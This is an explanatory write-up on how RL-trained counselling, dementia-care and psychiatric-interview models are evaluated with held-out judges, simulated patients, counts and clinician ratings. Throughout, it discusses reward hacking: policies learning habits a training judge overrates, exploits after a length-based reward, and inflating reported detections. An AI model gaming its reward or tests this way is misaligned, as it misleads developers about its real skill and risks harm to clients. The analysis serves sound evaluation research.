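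When a model reasons before it answers, its score also depends on how the evaluator combines different lines of reasoning. If half of these lines lead the model to give the real reply a probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.0002, the average of the two logarithms is −5.1, but the logarithm of the average probability is −2.3. The policy's score of −10.2 may therefore exaggerate its decline, though the best model in the table also reasoned first and scored −1.24.

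Log-probability, like any other score, is held out only from models that did not train on it, so it is an independent check on the judge-trained policies. For the two models that trained on real replies, measuring log-probability on new conversations tests whether the gain extends to new items, but the annotators' choices are better evidence that the replies improved.

### Counting behaviour and outcomes

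Counting how often the policy declined harmless requests would have revealed the refusals that GPT-OSS-120B misjudged. A program can also count the words in each reply, the questions in each turn, or the sentences that recur across conversations. A policy cannot make these counts more favourable by praising its own answer. Identifying some behaviours, such as refusals in unusual wording, may require a language model, but the model only has to answer a narrow question, and a person can check a sample of its answers.

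Counting questions captures little of their meaning, since "How long have you felt this way?" and "Have you tried cheering up?" each count as one. The best number also usually varies between clients, so an evaluator needs to compare the policy's transcripts with those of experienced counsellors. If the counsellors ask a question in 60% of their turns, the base model in 70% and the trained policy in 98%, the policy has probably learned a habit that its judge rewards. A policy that matched the counsellors' rate could still be asking the wrong questions.

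Counts become easy to game once they enter the reward. When Gandhi and colleagues added a length-based reward to discourage long replies, the policy learned other exploits. An evaluator should therefore keep some counts out of training, and choose them before seeing the policy's replies to avoid picking only counts that make the policy look good or bad.

A task outcome records whether the conversation achieved something. In a hypothetical test, 100 simulated clients have a suicide plan that they reveal only after careful questioning, and another 100 have none. After each conversation, the model reports on a form whether the client has a plan, and a program checks the form against the client's profile. The base model identifies 40 of the 100 plans, and the trained policy identifies 65. Warm phrases alone cannot produce that gain, but reporting a plan more often can, so false alarms among the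 clients without a plan matter just as much. If those rise from 5 to 30, the policy may be reporting plans more readily without having become better at asking about them.

This test needs no judge, but it still depends on the simulated client. A simulator that reveals its plan after any mention of safety makes the task too easy, and a policy trained with it may have learned that any mention is enough. Outcomes for real clients, such as a later fall in symptoms, avoid this problem, but they take weeks to measure and depend on much besides the conversation. A real client also cannot start afresh with a second model, so the evaluator needs two separate groups. Each group needs about 392 clients to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the 5% significance level.

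## Counselling models tested with other judges, skills and simulated clients

Researchers have trained models to act as cognitive behavioural therapists, motivational interviewers, dementia carers and psychiatric interviewers, then tested them with judges, clients or skills not used in training. Most of the gains carried over. But each test reused something from training, and training one group of models not to confront clients made them less persistent.

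### Two ways to rate a counsellor

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches clients to notice and question the thoughts behind their distress and try new behaviour. Supervisors often rate CBT therapists with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which scores eleven skills from 0 to 6. Four concern the structure of the session (agenda, feedback, pacing and homework) and three concern the relationship (understanding, interpersonal effectiveness and collaboration). The other four are guiding clients to their own conclusions, focusing on key thoughts and behaviours, choosing a strategy for change, and applying CBT techniques.

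The scale describes each even-numbered score. A therapist who sets no agenda gets 0, and one who sets a vague agenda gets 2. For a 4, therapist and client must agree on an agenda that names specific problems. For a 6, the therapist must also set priorities that suit the available time and keep to them. Raters still disagree, and Huang and colleagues note that an early study put the scale's reliability at 0.59.

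In motivational interviewing (MI), a counsellor whose client argues against a change, such as drinking less, should accept what the client says while keeping the change open for discussion. The counsellor can fail by *capitulating*, which means dropping the subject to keep the client comfortable, or by *confronting*, which means arguing, warning or giving orders. From a standard coding scheme for MI sessions, Chen and colleagues derived two scores:

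| Score | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Abandons the change | Argues, warns or directs |
| 1 | Drifts, with no link to the change | Offers generic empathy |
| 2 | Keeps the change under discussion | Reflects the client's stated position |
| 3 | Also opens a concrete next step | Reflects the underlying feeling or respects the client's freedom to choose |

A reply can score well on CBT skill and badly on MI attunement. The therapist model that Huang and colleagues trained told one simulated client, "You're describing a pattern of catastrophizing", and they cite the line as evidence of CBT skill. A strict MI rater might count it as correcting the client, which earns 0 for attunement.

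### TherapyGym's main result

TherapyGym trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, with Gemma 3 4B playing the clients and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the training judge. The team started with 106 client profiles, each describing a client's beliefs, automatic thoughts and ways of coping, and automatically expanded them to 13,093. Training used 17,920 conversations. The reward covered nine of the eleven CTRS skills, leaving out guided discovery and CBT techniques because clinicians had agreed too little about them.

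For the main test, the team used 20 profiles that they had kept out of training. Two CBT-trained clinicians rated 20 conversations from each model without knowing which model had produced them, and the training judge scored the same conversations. All scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| Skill | Training judge: base → trained | Clinicians: base → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.00 → 0.42 | 0.04 → 0.48 |
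| Feedback | 0.03 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.60 |
| Understanding | 0.43 → 0.77 | 0.26 → 0.67 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.58 → 0.78 | 0.38 → 0.67 |
| Collaboration | 0.15 → 0.68 | 0.15 → 0.55 |
| Pacing | 0.10 → 0.61 | 0.17 → 0.58 |
| Focusing | 0.10 → 0.70 | 0.13 → 0.67 |
| Strategy | 0.03 → 0.57 | 0.09 → 0.59 |
| Homework | 0.00 → 0.17 | 0.01 → 0.36 |
| Average | 0.16 → 0.59 | 0.15 → 0.57 |

The gain was almost the same whether the judge (0.43) or the clinicians (0.42) did the rating. On the original scale, the clinicians' average rating rose from about 0.9 to 3.4, where 3 means satisfactory. However, both clinicians coauthored the paper, and they may often have been able to guess which model they were reading, because the trained model's conversations contain agendas and homework that the base model's lack.

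Safety improved less according to the clinicians than according to the judge. Both checked for four failures: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or serious difficulty in daily life. The average failure rate fell from 0.38 to 0.13 according to the judge and to 0.20 according to the clinicians. With 20 conversations and four possible failures in each, that is a drop from 30 failures to 10 for the judge and to 16 for the clinicians.

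The judge normally reports too many failures. On a separate set of 116 conversations from ordinary models, it reported 129 failures, while the clinicians reported 71. With the trained policy, it reported six fewer than they did. This would be expected if the policy had partly learned to avoid what the judge notices, although so small a difference could easily be chance. The penalty for failures was clearly needed, because training without it raised the failure rate under the judge to 0.43, higher than before training.

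### Further checks on the trained therapist

Two judge models that were not used to compute the training reward scored 30 conversations from each policy, using the same rubric as the training judge.

| Judge | Base | Trained | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (training judge) | 0.190 | 0.591 | 0.401 | 50% |
| o3-mini | 0.436 | 0.763 | 0.328 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.311 | 0.790 | 0.479 | 70% |

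The last column shows the gain divided by the distance between the base model's score and a perfect score. By that measure, the improvement was larger with both held-out judges than with the training judge, so the gain probably does not consist mainly of habits that only Claude overrates. The three judges may still share errors, and they all used the same rubric.

One clinician who had not worked on the project rated 10 conversations from each model, again without knowing which model produced which. The average was 0.189 for the base model and 0.689 for the trained one. This is the best evidence that the coauthors did not simply favour their own model in their ratings, but the reported standard deviation of the base model's scores is oddly small, at 0.012. A single point on one of the nine skills changes a conversation's score by 1/54, or 0.019, and the coauthors' ratings of the base model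 had a standard deviation of about 0.09, judging by their confidence interval. Either the clinician gave nearly every base-model conversation the same total, or the paper has labelled standard errors as standard deviations.

Huang and colleagues took 320 conversations and rewrote two or three of the therapist's turns in each, adding CBT terms without improving the therapy. The average number of such terms rose from 1.87 to 6.38, while the training judge's score fell from 0.232 to 0.228. Making the same turns longer without jargon gave 0.227. A policy therefore could not have raised its score just by adding vocabulary or length. But reinforcement learning can find subtler tricks than these edits. It might, for example, teach a policy to ask "Does that make sense?" in every reply, which looks like seeking feedback. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not rule out subtler adaptation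 to the judge.

*Other ways of adapting the model.* The team also compared GRPO with three alternatives, using the training judge throughout:

| Method | Average of nine skills |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.228 |
| Fine-tuning on human therapists' replies | 0.147 |
| Direct Preference Optimization with the same reward | 0.342 |
| Better prompt, no training | 0.493 |
| GRPO | 0.593 |

In the main test, the prompt told both models only to act as professional CBT therapists who are colloquial and concise, and did not mention an agenda or homework. In the prompt row, a prompt optimised with the judge's feedback raised the base model's score by 0.265, or 73% of GRPO's gain. When asked, therefore, the base model could already do much of what the trained policy does. Training added the most in agenda-setting (0.417, against 0.142 with the optimised prompt) and guided discovery (0.750 against 0.258),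 but the optimised prompt did twice as well on homework.

The model that had learned from human therapists scored below its base model, possibly because imitating single replies from transcripts made it worse at running a session. The judge may also favour the way language models do therapy. On all eleven skills, it gave the trained policy 0.611, though a note in the paper says the team still needs to recompute this figure. It gave only 0.41 to 110 sessions led by human clinicians, which the dataset's creators had labelled high quality. This comparison is unfair to the clinicians because their sessions came from AnnoMI, a collection of MI demonstrations, and MI does not require CBT homework. The judge can still detect large differences in quality among human counsellors. It gave 23 low-quality sessions an average of 0.13, and it scored a high-quality session above a low-quality one in 93%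 of pairs.

*Unseen clients and unrewarded skills.* Two other simulators, Consistent MI and SimPatient, each played the client in 20 conversations per model. The judge scored all eleven skills, including the two that the reward left out:

| Simulated client | All eleven skills | Guided discovery | CBT techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.203 → 0.611 | 0.106 → 0.750 | 0.072 → 0.633 |
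| Consistent MI | 0.193 → 0.585 | 0.092 → 0.708 | 0.075 → 0.583 |
| SimPatient | 0.161 → 0.620 | 0.042 → 0.725 | 0.033 → 0.675 |

The gains with the unseen clients were 0.39 and 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the training client, so the policy evidently did not depend on quirks of the simulator it was trained with. Safety failures also fell, from 0.088 to zero with Consistent MI and from 0.163 to 0.038 with SimPatient. But all three clients were language models, and they may all open up more readily than many real clients.

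The two unrewarded skills improved by more than the average of the eleven. The policy may really have learned them, since they are close to what the reward covered. A therapist who works collaboratively and focuses on key thoughts will naturally ask questions that help clients reach their own conclusions. But the judge scored every skill in a single reading, so a good impression of one could have raised its marks for the others. Having the judge score guided discovery alone in a separate request would reduce this *halo effect*. The team excluded these skills because clinicians disagreed about them, so ratings from clinicians would be less conclusive here than usual.

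The team tested new judges and unseen clients, but never both together. The training judge scored all the conversations with unseen clients.

### What small samples and short sessions can show

Twenty conversations per model are enough to establish a gain this large. The 95% confidence intervals for the clinicians' averages were roughly 0.15 ± 0.04 and 0.57 ± 0.06. But 20 conversations are too few to learn much about rare failures. Neither the judge nor the clinicians found any inappropriate medical advice, but zero cases in 20 conversations is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

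Each conversation had ten turns, so the therapist spoke only five times. Huang and colleagues compare this to 10 or 15 minutes of online therapy. A policy that must show nine skills in five replies has an incentive to rush from the agenda to the homework, and an impatient client might leave. The format also does not test whether the therapist would remember the homework a week later or notice that the client had not done it.

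The judge agreed modestly with the clinicians, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.56 across skills and ranged from 0.30 for agenda-setting to 0.67 for collaboration and strategy. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.56 means the judge and a clinician would put about 70% of pairs of conversations in the same order. Two clinicians agreed with each other only slightly more, with a correlation of 0.58 on the 23 conversations both rated. A judge this noisy can still measure an average gain across many conversations, but it cannot reliably pick the better of two. These correlations come from models that had never trained on the judge's scores, so agreement might be lower for the trained policy.

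### More attunement, less persistence

The skills in TherapyGym mostly rose together, but Chen and colleagues studied a case where skills did not. They took 452 moments from AnnoMI in which a client argued against changing, and divided them by topic so that no test topic appeared in training. They then used Direct Preference Optimization to train three open models on pairs of replies. The worse reply in every pair was confrontational in one version and capitulated to the client in another.

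Three models from different families wrote the example replies, labelled them for training and judged the results, so the judge was held out. At each of the 142 test moments, it compared the trained model's reply with the base model's, first for keeping the session's goal alive and then for respecting the client's autonomy. A tie counted as half a win, so 50% means that the two models did equally well. The figures below are for models trained against confrontation, averaged over three runs each:

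| Base model | Confrontational replies before training | Persistence win rate | Attunement win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 39% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 38% | 55% |

Persistence fell in all nine runs. Attunement rose for two models but not for Qwen2.5-7B, which had been the most confrontational. In one test conversation, a client said he drank five or six beers over a whole evening. The base model replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how he felt about it. The trained model called his remark a good point and dropped the concern.

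Chen and colleagues think persistence fell because confronting a client and pursuing the goal often involve the same words. They also counted stock phrases such as "you should" and "have you considered", since counting needs no judge. The share of Qwen3's replies containing at least one such phrase fell from 31% to 22%, while replies stayed about the same length. Llama instead reflected the client's words more often.

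Training against capitulation had almost no effect. The base models capitulated in only 3% to 9% of their own replies, so there was little for training to correct. This left only 20 training pairs for Qwen2.5 and 47 for Llama, too few to show that the method cannot work. Training may have made Llama slightly less persistent, since the judge preferred the base model's persistence 36 times and the trained model's 17 times, with 89 ties.

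How far the policy drifted from its base model also mattered. When Chen and colleagues greatly loosened the constraint on this drift, the persistence win rate for Qwen3 fell to 26% and attunement rose to 73%. In the gold-model experiment described earlier, damage also increased as the policy moved further from its starting point, though here attunement improved while persistence declined.

Adding one sentence to the prompt worked better than training. The sentence told Qwen3 to reflect the client's position and respect their autonomy while keeping the session's direction open. The prompted model's win rate was 81% on attunement and 45% on persistence. Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of persistence comes from the optimisation and not from attunement itself. The evidence is thin, because the 95% interval for the prompted model's persistence runs from 37% to 53%, which includes the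 trained model's 40%. But the prompt clearly increased attunement more than training did, with no sign of a larger loss of persistence.

### Why the absolute scores missed the change

A ceiling on the scores hid the loss of persistence when the judge scored replies one at a time. In one run, Qwen3's average persistence fell from 2.923 to 2.915, about one point in total over 142 replies, and its attunement rose from 2.254 to 2.394. Both changes were within the margin of error. But when the judge compared replies from the same run side by side, it preferred the base model's persistence 76 times and the trained model's 42 times, with 24 ties.

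For example, "Would you like to think about cutting down?" and "What would be the first thing to change if you cut down this week?" both invite a next step, so both could earn a 3, but the second is more persistent when the two are compared side by side.

It is also debatable whether the lost persistence was worth keeping. A judge scored human counsellors from AnnoMI as much more attuned in high-quality sessions than in low-quality ones (averaging 1.56 against 0.49), but no more persistent (1.66 against 1.95). The base model's 2.92 for persistence is far above either group, so some of what training removed may have been excessive pushing. The reply about binge drinking shows that training sometimes also removed a warranted concern. To measure the balance, clinicians would have to judge whether a good counsellor would have made each push that training removed.

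### Asking the judge for a quotation

Chen and colleagues had to fix the persistence rubric before they could use it. In the first version, a score of 1 meant that the reply drifted passively, and a 2 meant that it maintained the direction implicitly. Two judges from different model families often disagreed about which of these scores to give, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.33 on whether a reply deserved at least a 2.

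The revised rubric allows a score of 2 or 3 only if the judge can quote words from the reply that keep the conversation on the change. If a client says that smoking helps her relax, the reply "That sounds stressful" contains no such words and gets at most a 1. "You enjoy the break it gives you, and you've also wondered about your breathing" can get a 2 if the judge quotes the second half. Developers can check a quotation more easily than they can settle an argument about whether a reply drifted.

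Kappa rose to 0.60 with the new rule. The two figures come from different sets of replies, 310 for the old rubric and 491 for the new one, so the rule may not account for the whole rise. Agreement on attunement, whose rubric did not change, fell from 0.86 to 0.74 between the same two sets (on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses). The second set was therefore not easier in general, which makes it more likely that the rule helped.

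Agreement between judges does not show that people would agree with them. Three coders with counselling training scored 96 replies, and their average kappa was 0.13 for persistence and 0.42 for attunement. One coder gave high persistence marks to pushy replies that the others marked down. The coders used a plain-language version of the rubric without the quotation rule, so it is unknown whether the rule would have helped them too. They did better with pairs, where their majority choice matched the judge's 76% of the time for persistence and 71% for attunement, excluding pairs with no majority and pairs that either the majority or the judge called a tie.

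The quotation rule affected the training labels and the absolute scores, but the instructions for side-by-side comparisons did not include it. The win rates therefore depend on how the judge interprets maintaining a goal. Each comparison also covers only one reply, so it can't show whether a counsellor who concedes a point returns to it later.

### When the reward comes from the simulated client

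Instead of asking a judge to rate each reply, a developer can reward the policy when the simulated client's condition improves. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, did this for dementia care. Their simulated patient produces speech along with labels for its behaviour, such as crying, frowning or pushing the carer away. Fixed rules turn these labels into a distress level, D, and a resistance level, R, each from 0 to 3. The rewards for turn t are

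D at turn t − 1 minus D at turn t

R at turn t − 1 minus R at turn t

A reply that takes the patient from crying (3) to frowning (1) earns 2 points for distress. Over a conversation, these rewards add up to the distress at the start minus the distress at the end, so the policy is not penalised for meeting a patient who is already upset. The training method then ranks the rewards against those from other conversations about the same scenario. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model also scores each conversation for progress with the care task, the carer's manner and the patient's final state. A conversation that fails a separate safety check receives a fixed negative value, whatever its other rewards.

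For the test, Song and colleagues changed the judge to Claude Opus 4.7, replaced the quality rubrics with three adapted from clinical sources, and used 200 new scenarios. The 9-billion-parameter policy scored 0.82 for caregiving quality, compared with 0.47 for its base model and 0.57 for a version fine-tuned on example conversations. Its rate of serious safety violations was 2.1%, compared with 22.4% for the base model and 14.1% for the fine-tuned version.

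The test still shared much with the reward. It used the same patient simulator, and its safety check covered the same four kinds of violation. One of the test rubrics, PACES, measures how the patient's agitation and cooperation change during the conversation, which is almost what the turn rewards measured. Adding those rewards to an earlier training method mainly improved the PACES score, which rose from 0.71 to 0.81, while the scores on the other two rubrics rose by only 0.01 each.

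Two of the test scores, naturalness and the realism of the carer's speech, had no direct counterpart in the reward. The policy scored 0.81 on naturalness and 0.84 on realism, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for the fine-tuned version. Ten annotators, six of them caregivers, also preferred the policy to the alternatives in side-by-side comparisons. These results make it less likely that the policy had merely found phrases that calm this simulator. A stronger test would use a different simulated patient, as Huang and colleagues did.

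RLVER, an earlier method for training empathetic models, has a similar design. Song and colleagues describe its reward as a simulated user's emotion score at the end of the dialogue. Testing the model with the same simulated user and the same score shows only whether the gain extends to new user profiles. Held-out evaluation therefore needs a different simulated user and a measure that does not come from the simulated user.

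### When the test has a correct diagnosis

Using the same measure for the reward and the test can be less risky in psychiatric diagnosis, because a patient's record supplies an answer. In *MIND*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to question simulated patients and then choose among depression, anxiety, a mixture of the two, and other conditions. They built the patients from 1,600 anonymised Chinese records and reserved 400 of them for testing. The reward included credit for a correct diagnosis, a language model's score for the reasoning, and credit for resolving questions that remained open.

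Diagnostic accuracy was rewarded in training and was also the main test measure. The trained system reached 69.0% with one patient simulator and 59.8% with a harder one. The same base model, fine-tuned on the same examples but without reinforcement learning, reached 53.4% and 44.0%. The overlap between reward and test matters less here than it would if both relied on a judge's opinion, because persuasive writing cannot make a diagnosis correct. The policy could still learn which diagnoses are more common in the records, or how the simulator tends to describe each condition.

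Li and colleagues checked whether the system's results depended on the simulator. When other models, GLM 4.7 and Llama 3 8B, played the patients, the system's lead over one of its strongest rivals stayed between 8.5 and 8.9 points. They also tested it on MDD-5k, a public set of finished conversations not used for training or tuning, where it was 53.8% accurate, compared with 42.5% for the version without reinforcement learning. That lead was about 11 points, down from about 16, but this test covers only part of the skill because the model reads a conversation that someone else conducted and asks no questions itself.

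The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the full system also uses a bank of reasoning notes made from the training records and substitutes a stored question when the one it generates looks unhelpful. With the easier simulator, accuracy was 65.7% without the bank and 67.1% without the fallback question, so most of the lead remained when either was removed.

Li and colleagues also used judges to check whether the system's statements were faithful to the patient's account and to its notes. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the system 8.3, the highest score of those compared, and GPT-4o ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Five reviewers, including one psychiatrist, read 160 cases without knowing which system produced each. They rated the system's professional reliability at 4.05, compared with 2.15 for the untrained Qwen3-8B. The training reward scored reasoning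 but did not directly score faithfulness, so these measures go somewhat beyond what the system was trained on.

The four studies held out different things:

| Trained model | Shared by reward and test | New in the test |
|---|---|---|
| CBT therapist | Nine skills and the safety criteria | Client profiles; in separate checks, judges, raters, simulators and two skills |
| Motivational interviewer | The two qualities that defined good replies | Topics, the judge and side-by-side comparison |
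| Dementia carer | The patient simulator, the safety criteria and the patient's distress | Scenarios, the judge and the quality rubrics |
| Psychiatric interviewer | The correct diagnosis | Patient records; in separate checks, simulators, finished conversations and human reviewers |

None of the tests had a person respond to the trained model. The tests of the motivational interviewing models came closest because AnnoMI's clients were people, but those clients had spoken their lines years before, so they could not react to what the model said.

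## Psychiatrists as patients and as raters

The psychiatric intake study by Schmidgall and colleagues tested a trained model in live conversations with people. In an intake, the clinician takes a history, considers possible diagnoses and proposes initial care. Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients, and 15 others rated the transcripts. The team then replaced the human raters with an automated one, and the human patients with simulated ones, to measure how each replacement changed the result.

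### Training with simulated patients

The policy was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. It practised on patients played by Gemini 3 Flash, each with a written history and a hidden diagnosis. Before each reply, the simulator assessed how the interviewer had behaved and updated the patient's mood and openness. A patient who felt understood might answer a question they would otherwise dodge. At the end of the interview, the policy submitted a ranked list of diagnoses and a management plan.

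Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the whole interview, and GRPO updated the policy. The reward was

3 × clinical score − safety penalties − procedural penalties

where the clinical score runs from 0 to 1. Diagnosis and management made up about half of that score, so warmth alone could not earn a high reward. A clinical score of 0.7 earned 2.1 points, but underestimating the urgency of the case cost 1.5 of them. Recommending a treatment that was unsafe for the patient cost 3 points. Long interviews lost points too, starting at 30 clinician turns and reaching the maximum loss of 1 point at 40.

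Only 48% of the practice cases were psychiatric. Another 35% came from general medicine, so that the policy would still recognise physical illnesses that look psychiatric, such as an overactive thyroid that causes anxiety. History-taking exercises made up 15%, and cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour made up 2%.

### The examination

Medical schools test students with *standardised patients*, who play the same case the same way for every candidate. In an Objective Structured Clinical Examination, examiners score each candidate's performance against a fixed list. Schmidgall and colleagues gave this kind of examination to the trained policy and its base model, with the same instructions for both. For each of 60 cases, one psychiatrist played the patient in two text conversations, one with each model, in random order and 48 hours apart.

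The psychiatrist followed a role sheet that listed which facts to volunteer, which to reveal only if asked directly, and which to reveal only after the interviewer had earned some trust. One case in the wider evaluation set is a 27-year-old software developer whose employer demands a psychiatric clearance. He talks freely about work, but admits to sleeping one or two hours a night only if asked. He started high-dose prednisone, a steroid, two weeks ago, but says so only after the interviewer has acknowledged his frustration and explained the medical reason for the question. The steroid caused his mania, so an interviewer who never learns about it could easily misdiagnose him with bipolar disorder.

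The team chose psychiatrists for the role because deciding whether a question deserves a guarded answer takes clinical judgement. But psychiatrists may play patients who match textbook descriptions more closely than real patients do.

Each transcript went to one of the 15 raters, none of whom had played a patient. The raters knew only that the study compared two AI systems, not that the transcripts came in pairs, and nobody rated both transcripts in a pair. They scored 18 clinical skills from 1 to 5 on a rubric adapted from a British examination for physicians, and compared the diagnoses and treatment plans with an answer key.

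### What the psychiatrists found

The team chose its main outcome before learning which transcripts came from which model. That outcome was the share of pairs in which the trained model had the higher total across the 18 skills and four diagnostic ratings. The trained model won 46 of the 60 pairs, or 76.7% (95% confidence interval 64.0% to 86.6%). Items marked "not applicable" counted as zero, which could have penalised short interviews unfairly, but the trained model still won 45 pairs when the team averaged only the applicable items.

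| Psychiatrists' ratings | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills (1–5) | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Complete and appropriate investigations | 28.3% | 50.0% |
| Complete and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Recommended an inappropriate treatment | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| Invented clinical details | 8.3% | 1.7% |

The last two differences could easily be chance. The improvement in clinical skills, with a d_z of 0.77, is much better established. It was largest for past medical history (1.21 points) and the review of physical symptoms (1.10 points). The team did not correct the secondary results for multiple testing, so a single barely significant result is weak evidence. However, the trained model's average was higher on all 18 skills.

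The gain therefore persisted with new patients, raters and measures, but the trained model's performance was still modest. A score of 3 means "satisfactory", and more than half of its treatment plans were incomplete or missing. The study did not compare the models with human clinicians, so it does not show how either model would rank among psychiatrists.

### Replacing the rater, then the patient

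An automated rater graded the same 120 transcripts. It then graded new conversations in which a simulated patient played the same 60 cases, four times with each model. The table gives d_z for each combination. The psychiatrists' overall figure is 0.71 rather than 0.77 because it also includes the four diagnostic ratings.

| | Human patient, psychiatrist rates | Human patient, automated rater | Simulated patient, automated rater |
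|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.71 | 1.48 | 2.11 |
| History and assessment | 0.88 | 1.29 | 2.15 |
| Alliance and communication | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.83 |
| Diagnosis | 0.55 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| Management | 0.31 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The automated rater was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also supplied the training reward. The Methods section describes the training and evaluation instances as "functionally independent", but they were copies of the same model, so the judge was not held out. The simulated patient was also the one used in training. The right-hand column therefore shows how the policy performs on new cases, with nearly everything else unchanged from training.

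*Replacing the rater* doubled the overall d_z, mainly because the gains varied less under the automated rater. The d_z statistic divides the average gain by the standard deviation of the gains, which was about 24% of the scale for the psychiatrists and 14% for the automated rater. The average gains themselves look similar in size. On the skills rubric, the psychiatrists' average gain was 0.73 points, or 18% of the distance from 1 to 5. The automated rater's average gain on the same transcripts was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 21%. This comparison is rough because the two rubrics contain different items.

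The psychiatrists' score differences vary more than the automated rater's, partly because a different psychiatrist rated each transcript in a pair. If a strict psychiatrist rated the trained model's transcript and a lenient one rated the base model's, the difference in their standards affected the measured difference between the models. The automated rater applied one standard throughout. Having one psychiatrist rate both transcripts would have removed this noise, but it would also have let that psychiatrist compare the two side by side.

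The ordinary effect size, which ignores the matching, also shows the drawback of using two raters. It was 0.97 for the skills rubric. If the two scores in each pair had risen and fallen together closely, d_z would have been higher than that, but it was 0.77, which implies a correlation of only about 0.2. The number of conversations also affects d_z. Averaging the four simulated conversations for each case raised it from 2.11 to 2.99 without changing the mean gain.

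*Replacing the patient* is easier to interpret, because the rater and the scale stayed the same. The mean gain was 0.34 with simulated patients and 0.21 when psychiatrists played the patients, so about 60% of the improvement remained. The base model scored 0.10 higher with simulated patients and the trained model 0.23 higher, so simulated patients were evidently easier for both. The trained model may have benefited more because it has habits that suit this particular simulator, or because a better interviewer gets more out of a cooperative patient. The chat interface also changed between the two settings, and the team did not test its effect separately.

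For management, the whole increase in d_z came from changing the rater, not the patient. The psychiatrists' management score was a single item, so it is noisier than the others. For alliance and communication, d_z doubled when the simulated patient replaced the human one.

### An outside judge

The first section mentioned a judge from another developer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. It measured a gain of 0.165, which is 61% of the 0.270 that Gemini 3.1 Pro measured. Both judges scored all 127 simulated cases, including the 60 used in the examination. These published scores are squared, which stretches differences near the top of the scale. Taking square roots of the average scores, which only approximates undoing the squaring, raises the share to about 66%.

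On easy and medium cases, the gain under the outside judge was about three-quarters of the gain under the training judge. That share was 41% on hard cases and 56% on the hardest tier. The policy may have adapted most to the training judge's scoring on cases where good clinicians could disagree about the answer. The outside judge may also give less credit for partial success, which is more common in hard cases.

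The outside judge still scored conversations from the training simulator, using the same rubric. The team did not compare its scores with the psychiatrists' ratings, so it is unclear whether the smaller gain it measured is more accurate.

### Choosing the better transcript

The kappa of −0.14 given earlier comes from these counts of which transcript each rater preferred:

| | Psychiatrist preferred trained | Psychiatrist preferred base |
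|---|---|---|
| Automated rater preferred trained | 41 | 14 |
| Automated rater preferred base | 5 | 0 |

The automated rater and the psychiatrists agreed on 41 of 60 pairs, or 68.3%. By chance, both would prefer the trained model in 55/60 × 46/60 of the pairs (70.3%) and the base model in 5/60 × 14/60 (1.9%), which makes 72.2%. Kappa is then

(0.683 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) = −0.14

The negative kappa is only weak evidence that the raters' preferences conflict. If the automated rater had picked its five base-model wins at random, there would have been a 25% chance that none were among the psychiatrists' 14. Kappa would have been −0.02 with one shared pair and 0.10 with two. The automated rater also scored all five as near ties.

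The published 95% interval, from −0.23 to −0.03, excludes zero, but it is too narrow. The team calculated it by repeatedly resampling the 60 pairs. None of those pairs was a base-model win for both raters, so no resample could contain one.

Agreement is higher when measured by the size of the score differences than by which model won. Across the 60 cases, the two raters' score differences between the models had a rank correlation of 0.40. With the automated rater fixed, the differences in simulated conversations had a correlation of only 0.14 with those in human ones. When both the patient and the rater changed, the correlation was 0.09, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.35. A developer who used the simulator to find the cases where training had helped most would have learned almost nothing about where psychiatrists saw the most improvement.

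Some of this is random variation between conversations, because each psychiatrist had only one conversation with each model per case. Even within the simulator, the differences from one set of conversations correlated at only 0.41 with those from the others.

Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that simulated evaluation can rank models but cannot measure how much they differ. Their evidence for the ranking comes from two models that were far apart. They did not test whether the simulator could correctly rank two similar checkpoints, which is what developers most often need.

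### Much longer interviews

The trained model asked psychiatrists far more questions than it asked the simulator, with a median of 60 clinician turns per interview compared with 16. The base model's median was 8 in both settings. The length of the trained model's interviews with psychiatrists also varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 10 to 102 turns.

In training, a 60-turn interview would have lost the full point for length. The policy had learned to finish simulated interviews in time, but this did not carry over to interviews with people. Human patients may have typed shorter answers or withheld more information, and the different interface may also have contributed.

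Longer interviews probably explain part of the improvement. An interviewer who asks 60 questions will cover more of the patient's history than one who asks 8, and the gains were largest in history-taking. If training taught the model to be thorough, that is a real gain in skill, although a patient in distress might not stay for 100 questions. Prompting the base model to keep asking questions might produce some of the same benefit, and this would be easy to test.

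The team measured the correlation, across pairs, between the score gain and the number of extra turns in the trained model's interview. It was 0.18 for the psychiatrists' scores (interval −0.09 to 0.43) and 0.41 for the automated rater's, so length may raise the automated rater's scores more.

Noise in the ratings could produce the same pattern, because it pulls correlations towards zero. If the turn counts contain no error, the observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the ratings' *reliability*, the share of their variation that isn't error. If the psychiatrists' score differences had a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.36 would appear as 0.18. A more direct check would look only at pairs of interviews that were similar in length. Such pairs should exist, because about a quarter of the trained model's interviews had 10 turns or fewer.

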